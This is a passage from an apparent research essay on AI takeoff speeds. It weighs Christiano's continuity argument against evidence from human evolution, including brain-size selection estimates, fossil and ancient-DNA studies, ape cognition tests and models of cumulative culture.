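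The model assumes that survival is constant and fertility is proportional to follicle count, so brain size can't affect fitness directly. It therefore can't show that selection on brains was absent in reality. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) compared the model's predictions with fossils and found mixed results. The predicted path to *Homo sapiens* matched relatively well, but the paths to *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster* swung unrealistically between large and small brains. They suggest testing rival models systematically against fossils and data on childhood brain growth. For now, the model shows only that a side metric can change greatly without selection having begun to favour it.

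### Does direct selection find the cliffs?

This explains how side metrics can change quickly. Christiano's argument also requires steady progress on the target metric. But tristanm argued in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* that direct selection is more likely to reach a landscape's cliffs.

Lande's equation supports him to some extent. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* explains that G deflects evolution away from the direction in which fitness would rise fastest. Selection still tends to move uphill, though, while a process selecting for something unrelated would climb much more slowly. With 100 uncorrelated traits of equal variance, the slope in a random direction is typically only about a tenth of the steepest slope. So direct selection for intelligence should reach any nearby cliff sooner, as the developer did in the threshold model.

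Selecting directly for a quantity can make its progress less steady. Reaching the threshold sooner doesn't have this effect by itself, because direct selection also speeds up progress before the threshold. In the threshold model, power sped up elevenfold whether the population arrived after 1,000 generations or 100. But suppose that developers select for power itself, and that their selection pressure on skill is 0.01 times the power gained from each extra unit of skill. Before the threshold, the pressure is 0.01, and both skill and power rise by 0.01 per generation. After it, the pressure is 0.11, so skill rises by 0.11 per generation and power by 11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Power now rises 121 times as fast as before, because selection on skill is 11 times as strong and each unit of skill adds 11 times as much power. The effect would be smaller for a developer who always kept the best tenth of designs,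 however large their lead.

Dairy cattle breeding is a milder example, without a cliff. Breeders rank animals by net merit, an index that combines economically important traits and so is close to a direct measure of what they want. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the index rose by an average of $13 a year for Holstein bulls entering service in 2000–2004, $40 in 2005–2009, and $85 since about 2010. The latest speedup came mainly from DNA tests, which let breeders choose bulls before they had any milking daughters and so roughly halved the time between generations. Breeders wanted profitable cows throughout, but their progress became more than six times as fast within about a decade because they got better at selecting.

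tristanm acknowledged that the opposite could happen. Direct selection can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, while selection for something else might move a design away from there and onto a steep slope. In such a landscape, progress would be smooth for someone pursuing intelligence directly and sudden for someone pursuing another goal, as Christiano needs. tristanm also warned that researchers may not be limited to small steps, as evolution is, since one large insight could take them straight from one design to a much better one.

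The main reply in the comments was that strong selection for intelligence began late. If it began only in hominins, or even only in *Homo sapiens*, then what came before is irrelevant to how quickly such selection works, and progress since then could have been fast but continuous. The sudden change of pace would then mark the start of selection rather than a discontinuity. Another commenter objected that if evolution stumbled on intelligence while optimizing for something else, people could too, especially if they were looking for it.

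The reply is coherent, but its truth depends on biology. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* repeats it and adds that there is no evidence that evolution put roughly constant effort into human intelligence. That is a fair criticism of assuming constant effort, but it is not evidence that the effort changed. When a reader asked what supported the claim that evolution had briefly switched to selecting for intelligence, the author referred back to Christiano's argument. Measurements of past selection on hominin brains would be much better support.

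### What the landscape has to be like

Christiano can weaken the argument from human evolution without knowing much about design space. If a change in what selection favoured could explain the human record about as well as a threshold could, the record gives us little reason to expect a threshold. This explanation works only if the skills that selection favoured in apes overlapped little with those that technology requires, and if changes were available that would have improved the neglected skills quickly once selection began to favour them.

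Predicting smooth progress in AI requires stronger assumptions. Usefulness has to rise fairly gently along the routes developers take, without a threshold like the one in the rival model. The easy improvements also have to be available early, while systems are still weak. Christiano accepts that simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at technology, so someone selecting for technology would find at least one steep stretch in the landscape. If developers can get those gains with systems far below chimpanzee level, the benefits will arrive early and gradually. If the gains are available only once a system has most of a chimpanzee's other abilities, developers could select for usefulness from the first day and still see a sudden rise.

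## How strongly did natural selection act on intelligence?

A change in selection can explain the jump in human intelligence only if selection for intelligence was weak or misdirected in apes and then changed in the human line. Nobody can test the intelligence of extinct hominins, so most of the evidence comes from skulls, whose inner volume shows roughly how large the brain was.

### An estimate from brain size

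According to González-Forero, hominin brains tripled in size over about four million years, and a female generation lasted about 23 years. Brain volume therefore grew by an average of about 0.00063% per generation over roughly 174,000 generations. For a brain of 450 ml, typical of *Australopithecus*, this is about three cubic millimetres per generation.

The breeder's equation gives how much larger the parents' brains had to be than the population average. We assume that the logarithm of brain volume had a standard deviation of 0.1 within a population, so a brain one standard deviation above average was about 10% larger, and that heritability was 0.5. Nobody can measure either value in extinct populations. On these assumptions, the parents' average had to exceed the population's by only 0.00013 standard deviations. If brains tripled in three million years, with generations of 25 years, the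 figure rises to about 0.0002. Halving both the assumed standard deviation and heritability would raise the figure from 0.00013 to 0.0005.

An individual with a 10% larger brain needed only about 0.013% more surviving offspring than average, or one extra in about 8,000. A breeder who let only the larger-brained half of each generation reproduce would be selecting more than 6,000 times as strongly. Brains would then triple in fewer than 30 generations, if genetic variation did not run out and mothers could still give birth safely.

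This fits the claim that selection was weak. It also suggests that hominins had enough genetic variation in brain size. Most of the time, the benefits of a slightly larger brain barely outweighed the drawbacks. But we can't tell from the estimate whether selection was misdirected, since brains could have grown because they helped hominins find fruit or because they helped them make tools.

### What a small average can hide

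The estimate is a net figure, and the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain may both have been large. In González-Forero's model, a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Unlike other apes, human children also prioritize brain growth over body growth. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes that this leaves them smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for larger brains and found both benefits and drawbacks.

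Suppose that a 10% larger brain helped a hominin find enough extra food to raise 5% more young, but that its drawbacks reduced the number by 4.987%. The net gain would be the 0.013% in our estimate. If a new food source or tool then raised the benefit of the same brain from 5% to 6%, the net gain would be about 1%, roughly 80 times as large. When benefits and drawbacks nearly cancel, a modest change in a species' way of life can greatly change the selection pressure. Christiano's premise that the fitness value of a skill can change quickly is therefore plausible even for a trait with drawbacks as large as the brain's. The stronger pressure would last only until brains had grown enough for the drawbacks to catch up with the benefits.

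Selection may also have been concentrated in short periods. If all the growth took place in 1% of the generations, selection in those generations was 100 times as strong as the average. Selection may even have reversed direction. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ancient genomes, gives a clear example of a reversal. A variant of the gene *TYK2* that makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9% of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Its carriers had an advantage of about 2.3% during the rise and a disadvantage of about 1.9% during the fall. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would see a small rise and infer weak selection.

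### Did selection favour brains directly?

Brains could also have grown because selection favored other traits genetically correlated with brain size, so the estimate does not show that larger brains were themselves useful. Researchers have tried to settle this with mathematical models of how brains and bodies grow.

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models females who use energy to grow their brains and learn skills, and use the skills to get more energy. Each female faces some mix of four challenges: looking for food alone, looking for food with a partner, competing with another individual, and joining a partner to compete with another pair. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix that would produce the brain and body sizes of each hominin species. The best match for *Homo sapiens* was 60% looking for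 food alone, 30% looking for food with a partner and 10% competing in pairs, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals it was 80% looking for food alone and 20% looking for food with a partner.

In the model, competition between individuals can start an arms race in brain size, but large brains need too much energy for the race to produce stable brains of human size. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on their partners' brains instead of using energy to grow large ones themselves. These results count somewhat against Yudkowsky's 2008 account, in which hominins became intelligent largely by outwitting one another. They also weaken the claim that selection on hominins was misdirected, since finding and processing food seems closer to technology than politics does.

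The researchers chose these percentages, however, because they reproduced the brain and body sizes that the model was supposed to explain, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on how hominins divided their time. The model's results also depend heavily on which ancestor it starts with. One small-bodied ancestor evolved into an animal with no brain under the same conditions that produce a modern human brain from an australopithecine ancestor.

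In González-Forero's 2024 version of the model, brain growth is a by-product of selection for fertility. An earlier study he discusses had concluded that selection for brain size must have driven the growth, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that genetic correlations stayed constant for millions of years. His model doesn't make those assumptions, but it does assume there was no direct selection on brains.

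Much of this disagreement is about what counts as selection. Direct selection is a trait's effect on fitness with all other traits held fixed. Total selection also includes the trait's effects through other traits. In the model, a larger brain allows a female to learn more and so get more food, which supports more ovarian follicles. Total selection therefore favoured larger brains when the expansion began. It typically turned slightly negative only near modern human brain size, and total selection for skill remained positive even then.

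Total selection is the more relevant kind for Christiano's argument. A company that wants profit will keep an AI system that reasons better if the system earns more, even though the company may not value reasoning for its own sake. Similarly, mutations for larger brains spread in the model because they eventually led to more offspring. The by-product result therefore does not show that there was no selection for intelligence. The model does give Christiano some support in another respect, because the changes in living conditions that lead to modern brains also alter total selection on them.

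### Did the pressure change?

If selection for larger brains became stronger, brain size should have started to increase faster. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues looked for such an acceleration in 285 fossil skulls. They repeated their analysis with 1,000 plausible family trees and 1,000 versions of the data, because the hominin family tree is disputed and fossils are often hard to date or assign to a species.

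Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and that the appearance of new species did not explain the growth. Brains also grew faster in more recent species (a correlation of 0.74). Growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. They concluded that no single constant, weak pressure drove the whole expansion, and that the intensity of selection probably differed between species and periods. This is evidence against the roughly constant selection that Yudkowsky assumed in 2008.

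The 2019 paper *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reached a similar result by comparing species. It measured the difference between each hominin's brain size and the size predicted from its body, then compared several models of how that difference grew. Accelerating growth towards larger brains fitted best. It beat steady growth by 5.8 points on a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, which means the data favoured acceleration by about 18 to 1. With so few hominin species, this evidence is respectable but not overwhelming.

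*Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review, also reports that brains grew about fourfold in seven million years, but it finds long periods in which they hardly changed. It argues that social competition or other processes within species should have produced smoother growth. Neither the review nor the study by Püschel and colleagues supports a constant rate of growth. The study has the stronger method, because it separated trends within species from differences between them and checked other ways of classifying the fossils. But it had few skulls from the earliest species, where a slow trend would be hardest to distinguish from no trend.

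The 2023 review puts the earliest hominin brains, about seven million years ago, at around 350 ml. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 ml by about three million years ago, and modern human and Neanderthal brains reached 1,350 to 1,500 ml. Brain volume therefore grew by about 6% per million years between seven and three million years ago and about 44% per million years after that, which is about six times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If spread and heritability stayed the same throughout, the average selection differential would also have been about six times as large. This comparison is rough, because some of the increase came from larger bodies and the estimate for the earliest brains rests on very few fossils.

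So the fossil record does contain roughly the kind of change the objection depends on, though its cause is less clear. Püschel and colleagues say that the acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains helped hominins develop technology, language or more complex societies, which in turn made larger brains more useful. If so, selection changed because gains in intelligence had begun to bring larger benefits, and AI developers might find the same.

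The timing of brain growth also fits poorly with the growth of human power. Brain growth sped up well over two million years before farming, and human brains shrank somewhat in the last ten thousand years, when human power grew most. Whichever side is right about why selection strengthened, a gradual strengthening over more than 100,000 generations doesn't look much like a discontinuity.

### What intelligence is worth to an elephant

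Selection for intelligence could also become stronger when a species takes up a way of life in which intelligence is more useful. In a 2021 transcript, the AI forecasting researcher Carl Shulman discusses with Yudkowsky why other large animals did not become as intelligent as humans. Shulman began with human jobs. He put the correlation between IQ and success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for less complex jobs and about 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual work. He guessed that it would be lower still for animals that have no hands, graze, or filter small prey from the sea. If it were 0.1 or 0.05 for elephants and orcas, he said, intelligence would bring them 4 to 10 times less fitness.

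These figures are rough guesses, because success at work is not the same as reproductive success, and nobody has measured how strongly intelligence affects the number of calves an elephant raises. The sixfold change in hominin brain growth falls within Shulman's range, but this does not test his argument, because he compared humans with elephants and orcas rather than with earlier apes.

Even on its own numbers, the argument leaves part of the puzzle unexplained. Shulman noted that an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human and an orca more than 60 times as much. Animals' energy use rises more slowly than their weight, roughly as weight to the two-thirds or three-quarters power. By that rule, elephants and orcas use about 12 to 22 times as much energy as humans, so the same brain would take up a much smaller share of their energy budget. A return that is 4 to 10 times lower does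 not fully offset this. Shulman said he did not find the available explanations fully satisfying and wanted more detailed data on how genetic differences other than brain volume had evolved.

He also suggested why a species might improve quickly once intelligence became more valuable. Harmful mutations constantly arise in the many genes that affect the brain, and selection removes them more slowly when clear thinking matters less to survival. Animals that depend less on clear thinking should therefore carry more of these mutations. If their way of life changed, selection could improve their thinking just by removing the mutations, without finding any new design. This would be one source of the easy improvements that Christiano expects in a neglected trait. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between humans and apes came from removing such mutations.

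### Is brain size a good enough measure?

Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across distantly related species. An elephant's brain has about 2.5 times the mass of a human's and three times as many neurons, but 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which may need them to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. A capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than a capybara but more than three times as many cortical neurons. Shulman took such differences as evidence that primates and birds had evolved a better way to pack neurons.

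Hominins are closely related and probably packed their neurons in much the same way, so brain size should be more informative about them. One exception is *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 ml, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*, yet it made sophisticated tools, so something other than volume must have mattered a great deal.

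Brain volume also accounts for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in cognitive ability among living people, based on Shulman's figure of 0.3 to 0.4 for the correlation between them. The genetic correlation in one study he cited was only 0.24. Most of the genetic differences in cognitive ability must therefore involve something else, perhaps curiosity, attention, the length of childhood or the willingness to follow a long chain of thought. Natural selection could have acted strongly on any of these without visibly changing the skull.

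We can use the genetic correlation to adjust the original estimate. If selection favoured only cognitive ability, brains grew as a by-product, and both traits had a heritability of 0.5, then selection on cognitive ability would have to be about four times as strong as our estimate for brain size. An individual one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability would have had about 0.05% more surviving young, which is still very weak selection on average. But the correlation comes from living humans and may have been quite different in *Australopithecus*, and the calculation leaves out any selection on ability that did not affect brain volume.

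### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA lets researchers study genetic variants instead of skulls, but only for the recent past. Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 living people. They tested whether each variant's frequency kept moving in the same direction over time by more than the individuals' genetic relatedness would predict. They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants associated with a trait in living people.

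The average score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 (±0.12) standard deviations over ten thousand years. The scores for years of schooling and household income rose too. Most of these changes happened more than about 2,000 years ago. At 29 years per generation, the intelligence score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Under the assumptions of our first estimate, brain size rose by about 0.00009 genetic standard deviations per generation, so the recent change was more than 20 times as fast. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that selection over a short period can differ greatly from its long-term average.

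Migration is the most obvious alternative explanation. If farmers moved into a region and largely replaced its inhabitants, the frequencies of many variants would change without selection. Akbari and colleagues found an enormous apparent trend in the score for height, but it disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. A 2024 study, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, likewise attributes height differences between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection. The rise in the schooling score survived the correction. It also appeared when the researchers used genetic effects measured in East Asians, who have a different population history, and, more weakly, when they used comparisons within families. Migration is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

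It is much harder to tell which trait selection was favouring. For most of this period, nobody went to school or took intelligence tests. Many of the variants associated with more schooling today are also associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting mainly on metabolism. The anthropologist John Hawks adds, in his commentary on the study, *How human evolution has been speeding up*, that genetic scores developed in living populations may not apply to ancient ones, because variants that occur together today may not have done so in the past.

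Other studies had mixed results. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also found a rising score for general cognition, in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians from roughly the last 19,000 years, but no change in a score linked to language. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) found that cognition-related scores stayed flat or fell slightly before farming. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants associated with dyslexia in the past 15,000 years. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) found only 31 clear signals of selection on individual variants among 7,244 people from five world regions, compared with 479 in the larger West Eurasian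 study. Differences in sample size and method probably explain much of that gap, but it is too early to treat the West Eurasian results as typical of humanity.

One reason human evolution sped up recently, according to Hawks, is that populations grew more than a hundredfold, so useful mutations arose far more often. This explanation involves neither a new target nor a threshold in design space. He also stresses that people created many of the new selection pressures themselves by farming, herding animals and living in larger groups, so in those cases cultural change came before selection.

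If selection did favour cognitive ability in this period, that would support Christiano's claim that its fitness value can change quickly. Akbari and colleagues also note that selection in Iceland reversed during the last century, lowering the score for schooling. But none of this can explain how humans came to invent farming. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants associated with brain volume, so someone studying only skulls from the last ten thousand years would have missed the change.

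## What do chimpanzees lack, and did selection overlook it?

Researchers can't tell from skulls which abilities improved, but they can give living apes and people the same tests. If natural selection neglected the abilities behind technology, as Christiano argues, humans should outperform chimpanzees by much less on tasks that chimpanzees have had to do for millions of years, such as finding food, than on tasks that use those abilities.

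### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 tasks. The physical tasks tested skills that primates use in foraging: tracking hidden food, judging quantities, understanding causes and using tools. The social tasks tested communication, learning from a demonstration and understanding what others see and intend. If large brains simply made humans better at everything, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

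| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Following a hidden reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Telling working tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
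| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children's lead came almost entirely from the social ones. About two thirds of that lead came from learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children would have led by about 69% to 49% on the social tasks.

Christiano's objection predicts the tie on foraging skills. The social results are harder to interpret, because apes have also needed to read one another for millions of years, yet the children were better at following a person's gaze and guessing what the person wanted. But Herrmann and colleagues chose social tasks that matter for taking part in a culture, such as taking a hint about food from a helpful human, which is not much like outwitting a rival chimpanzee.

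The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on most of the physical tasks too. The researchers chose toddlers because they wanted children who had not yet been to school. They believe that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities, and so that older children's lead over chimpanzees would come mostly from what other people teach them. But human brains also keep maturing for many years after the age of two, and nobody can ethically raise a child without culture to find out how much each contributes.

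Humans also designed and ran the tests. The researchers reply that in earlier studies, apes did no better on these social tasks when another ape took the experimenter's place. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness did not predict social scores. A later result is more worrying. Other researchers gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes overall, although chimpanzees have much larger brains. Either chimpanzees are barely more intelligent than macaques, or the tests miss much of what a larger brain is for. If they miss it in chimpanzees, they may miss it in children too, which makes the tie weaker evidence.

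### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

In one well-known case, a chimpanzee seemed to beat adult humans at a memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9. They then briefly showed five numerals on a touch screen before covering them with white squares, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A young male called Ayumu was right about 79% of the time even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen. Nine university students did much worse at that speed. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the students' average.

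But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched him. In a later experiment, two trained students clearly beat him. A 2019 experiment that needed little training may be a fairer comparison. In it, chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-old children, according to the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*.

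So there is no good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Still, the gap in memory is small compared with the gap in technology. Christiano's argument requires roughly that chimpanzees have some mental ability, and they do remember as much as a seven-year-old child.

### Did human fitness jump?

Christiano says that evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it optimizes, which is fitness, so we should also ask how fitness changed. No one can count the surviving offspring of ancient hominins, but population size gives a rough idea of how well the species as a whole was doing.

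Suppose there were 100,000 humans 300,000 years ago and five million when farming began, about ten thousand years ago. Both population estimates are very uncertain. With generations of 25 years, the population grew by about 0.03% per generation, so an average couple had 2.0007 children who survived to have children of their own. Starting with 10,000 people instead would raise the growth rate only to about 0.05%. Since farming began, the population has grown to more than eight billion, or by about 1.9% per generation, which means an average couple had about 2.04 surviving children.

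For almost all the time that human biology was changing, human fitness, as measured by population, hardly changed. Five million people spread over every continent except Antarctica is about one person per 26 square kilometres, and chimpanzees in good forest live more densely than that. Herrmann and colleagues mention that apes are much more genetically variable than humans. Small populations lose variation faster, so this is some reason to think that there were often no more of our ancestors than of theirs.

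This partly supports Christiano's claim about the target metric. However, when fitness, the metric that natural selection favours, did take off, it grew more than fifty times as fast as before within a few hundred generations, which is very abrupt by evolutionary standards. The biological change was essentially complete by then, so most of this growth must have come from a larger stock of knowledge.

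### Ngo's three explanations

Humans can build up such a stock because they have cumulative culture, meaning that they learn from one another and improve what they learn until it goes well beyond what one person could invent. Christiano wrote about technology, science and culture together, but in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* Ngo concentrated on culture, because much of intellectual work is absorbing and building on other people's knowledge, and because it is much easier to say what the beginnings of culture would look like than the beginnings of science.

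He divided the skills behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as recognising faces and reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. No other animal has even a simple language, not even parrots, which can pronounce words well.

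Ngo then asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and gave this a probability of about 50%. Shah thought the answer was obviously yes, because otherwise humans could not have evolved. Ngo explained that by simple changes he meant ones that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in a fairly short period, say 100,000 years, which is far less than the time since humans split from chimpanzees.

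He offered three possible reasons why other species never developed advanced cultural skills and estimated how likely each was to be the most important. He called the estimates very rough.

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What someone breeding animals for culture would see |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Little benefit at first, then a rapid rise |
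| The skills are useful, but selection does not favour them directly | 45% | Early and fairly steady benefits |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Slow progress at first, then rapid progress |

Only the explanation that selection neglected a useful skill, to which Ngo gives 45%, supports Christiano's objection. The other two imply that an animal has to reach a certain level before culture takes off, however directly someone selects for it. Ngo's estimates therefore make a real threshold slightly more likely than not.

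### When does copying start to pay?

Ngo thinks culture might be useless at first mainly because it depends on accurate copying. Suppose one animal invents a skill, and each learner copies it correctly with probability p before passing it on. The second animal has the skill with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, so the expected length of the chain is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). At 90% accuracy the average chain is 10 animals long, and at 95% it is 20. Improving accuracy from 50% to 55% would lengthen it only from 2 to 2.2. The average length rises smoothly, but very steeply as copying approaches perfection.

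If several animals can learn from each skilled one, copying accuracy has a true threshold. Suppose an average of 1.2 young apes get the chance to learn from each skilled ape. At 80% accuracy, each skilled ape leaves 0.96 skilled successors on average, and the skill dies out after reaching about 25 apes. At 85%, each leaves 1.02, and the skill can spread through the whole population. Most inventions will still disappear by chance, as most useful mutations do, but about one in 25 will last.

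A commenter on Ngo's post objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Even if each skill has its own threshold, a species whose copying slowly improved would cross these thresholds one at a time, so the number of skills it could keep might rise gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point and that his argument was not conclusive, but he replied that accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. For example, if a house takes ten steps to build, a learner who gets each step right 90% of the time will get the whole house right only 35% of the time. At 95% per step this rises to 60%, and at 99% to 90%.

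Ngo also relied on simulations in Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), which compared how much cultural accumulation depended on copying traits accurately, inventing new ones, modifying old ones and combining them. Accurate copying mattered most, combination and modification mattered less, and new invention hardly mattered. This fits the ape tests, in which children far outperformed apes at learning from a demonstration but not at solving physical problems. Humans may have needed only to become much better than other apes at preserving existing inventions, without becoming much more inventive.

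*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), a review, describes experiments in which chains of people make and pass on objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. The objects improve more reliably when participants can teach or talk to one another, and in larger or partly connected groups. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that people who only saw the previous person's basket improved the design as much as people who watched or had lessons, although they copied less accurately. Teaching mainly made the baskets more robust. Those participants could work out how a basket had been made, and they switched to other materials when the previous basket had performed badly. Accurate copying may therefore be less essential for a species that reasons well about causes, and such reasoning is a general skill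 of the kind Ngo thought culture might need.

Very simple accumulation needs hardly any of this. Homing pigeons fly more efficient routes over successive generations when experienced birds fly with newcomers, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduces the effect in simulated agents that lack sophisticated communication or thought. This kind of improvement soon stops, because a route can only get so straight, but it shows that there are useful stages between having no cumulative culture and having the human kind.

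### A valley that selection has to cross

Even if culture would help a species, being good at copying others may not help the first animals that can do it. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this argument in 1996 to explain why many animals have culture but very few have cumulative culture. An animal that copies well gains little if the others know nothing worth copying, and it still has to grow and feed the extra brain tissue. Skills worth copying will not build up until many animals copy well.

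Suppose that learning a complex skill gives an ape 10% more surviving offspring, but the brain tissue needed to copy it reduces that number by 1%. If an ape has only a 2% chance of living near someone with such a skill, the average gain is 0.2%, and selection will remove the ability to copy. If the chance is 50%, the average gain is 5%, and selection strongly favours the same ability. Biologists call the stretch where the ability reduces fitness a fitness valley. Selection depends only on present effects on reproduction, so a species will usually not cross the valley.

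In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated when a species might cross it. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations, which would be five or six million years for humans. Each individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. A larger brain can hold more knowledge, but the burden it imposes rises with the square of its size. Knowledge helps individuals survive and have offspring, and it allows a group to grow larger. An individual that learns alone acquires an amount of knowledge that depends on its brain size, while one that learns from another acquires, on average, a fixed share of what that individual knew, called transmission fidelity.

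Knowledge can grow even if learners typically retain less than the people they copy knew, because some learners do better than average and the next generation can copy them. Suppose that learners retain an average of 90%, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of that average, and that everyone in the next generation copies whoever knows most. In a group of four, the best learner will reach about 99% of the previous best, so knowledge slowly decays. In a group of five, the best learner reaches 100.5%, and in a group of ten, about 104%. A small change in group size can turn decline into growth. Ngo also mentioned this possibility, citing Robin Dunbar's theory that human brains grew because people had to deal with larger groups.

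In the simulation, a species had cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone. When everyone began by learning from others, species developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of social learning passed about 85%. When everyone began by learning alone, which the researchers consider more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 100%. They admit they deliberately made conditions hard for social learners, which may exaggerate the figure. Once a species developed cumulative culture, larger brains, larger groups and more knowledge reinforced one another, and brains expanded rapidly.

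Other conditions had to be right. Ancestors had to be clever enough to discover things worth copying, but not so good at learning alone that copying others brought no advantage. Knowledge had to be useful enough in their environment to offset the burden of a large brain. Competition between individuals also had to be weak, because when the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, populations evolved large brains for learning alone, rarely switched to learning from others, and often died out.

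Both sides of the debate can use this result. Strong individual selection for knowledge prevented the change that would eventually have produced the most knowledge, which is the kind of failure Christiano described. A breeder who wanted culture could reward accurate copying itself and get the species across the valley much faster. But the breeder would also meet the model's steep rise on the far side. We cannot use the model to estimate how quickly copying would improve under either kind of selection, because Muthukrishna and colleagues held copying fidelity constant within each run.

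*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) models when accurate copying would evolve. Crude copying evolves in the model when learning alone is demanding and infrequent, and it works well for simple traits and easy problems. The conditions for accurate copying are stricter, which could explain why so many animals learn from one another but so few accumulate culture. This supports Ngo's suggestion that advanced cultural skills need other abilities first. By contrast, *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* argues that a rudimentary cumulative culture probably came before specialised teaching and then made teaching more valuable. That would be a gradual route like the one in Christiano's account, where the fitness value of a skill rises as the species changes.

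Dogs are perhaps the best evidence that selection can improve neglected social skills quickly. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and that people have in a sense selected dogs to live in human cultures. Domestication took tens of thousands of years at most, well within Ngo's limit of 100,000. But dogs do not accumulate culture, which requires much more than understanding a pointing finger.

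### Learning what nobody could invent

The explanation Ngo thought least likely was that cultural skills are too complex for an animal like a chimpanzee to acquire. One version of this idea is that apes cannot copy know-how at all. Its supporters argue that when chimpanzees in one forest all use the same technique, each has reinvented it, perhaps after others drew its attention to the right place or object. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they cannot invent themselves.

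van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a puzzle box in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None managed it in three months, although many tried, and none seems to have managed it in the eight months after that, when the researchers checked the boxes less closely. The researchers then trained one female in each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days and let the others watch. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned the trick.

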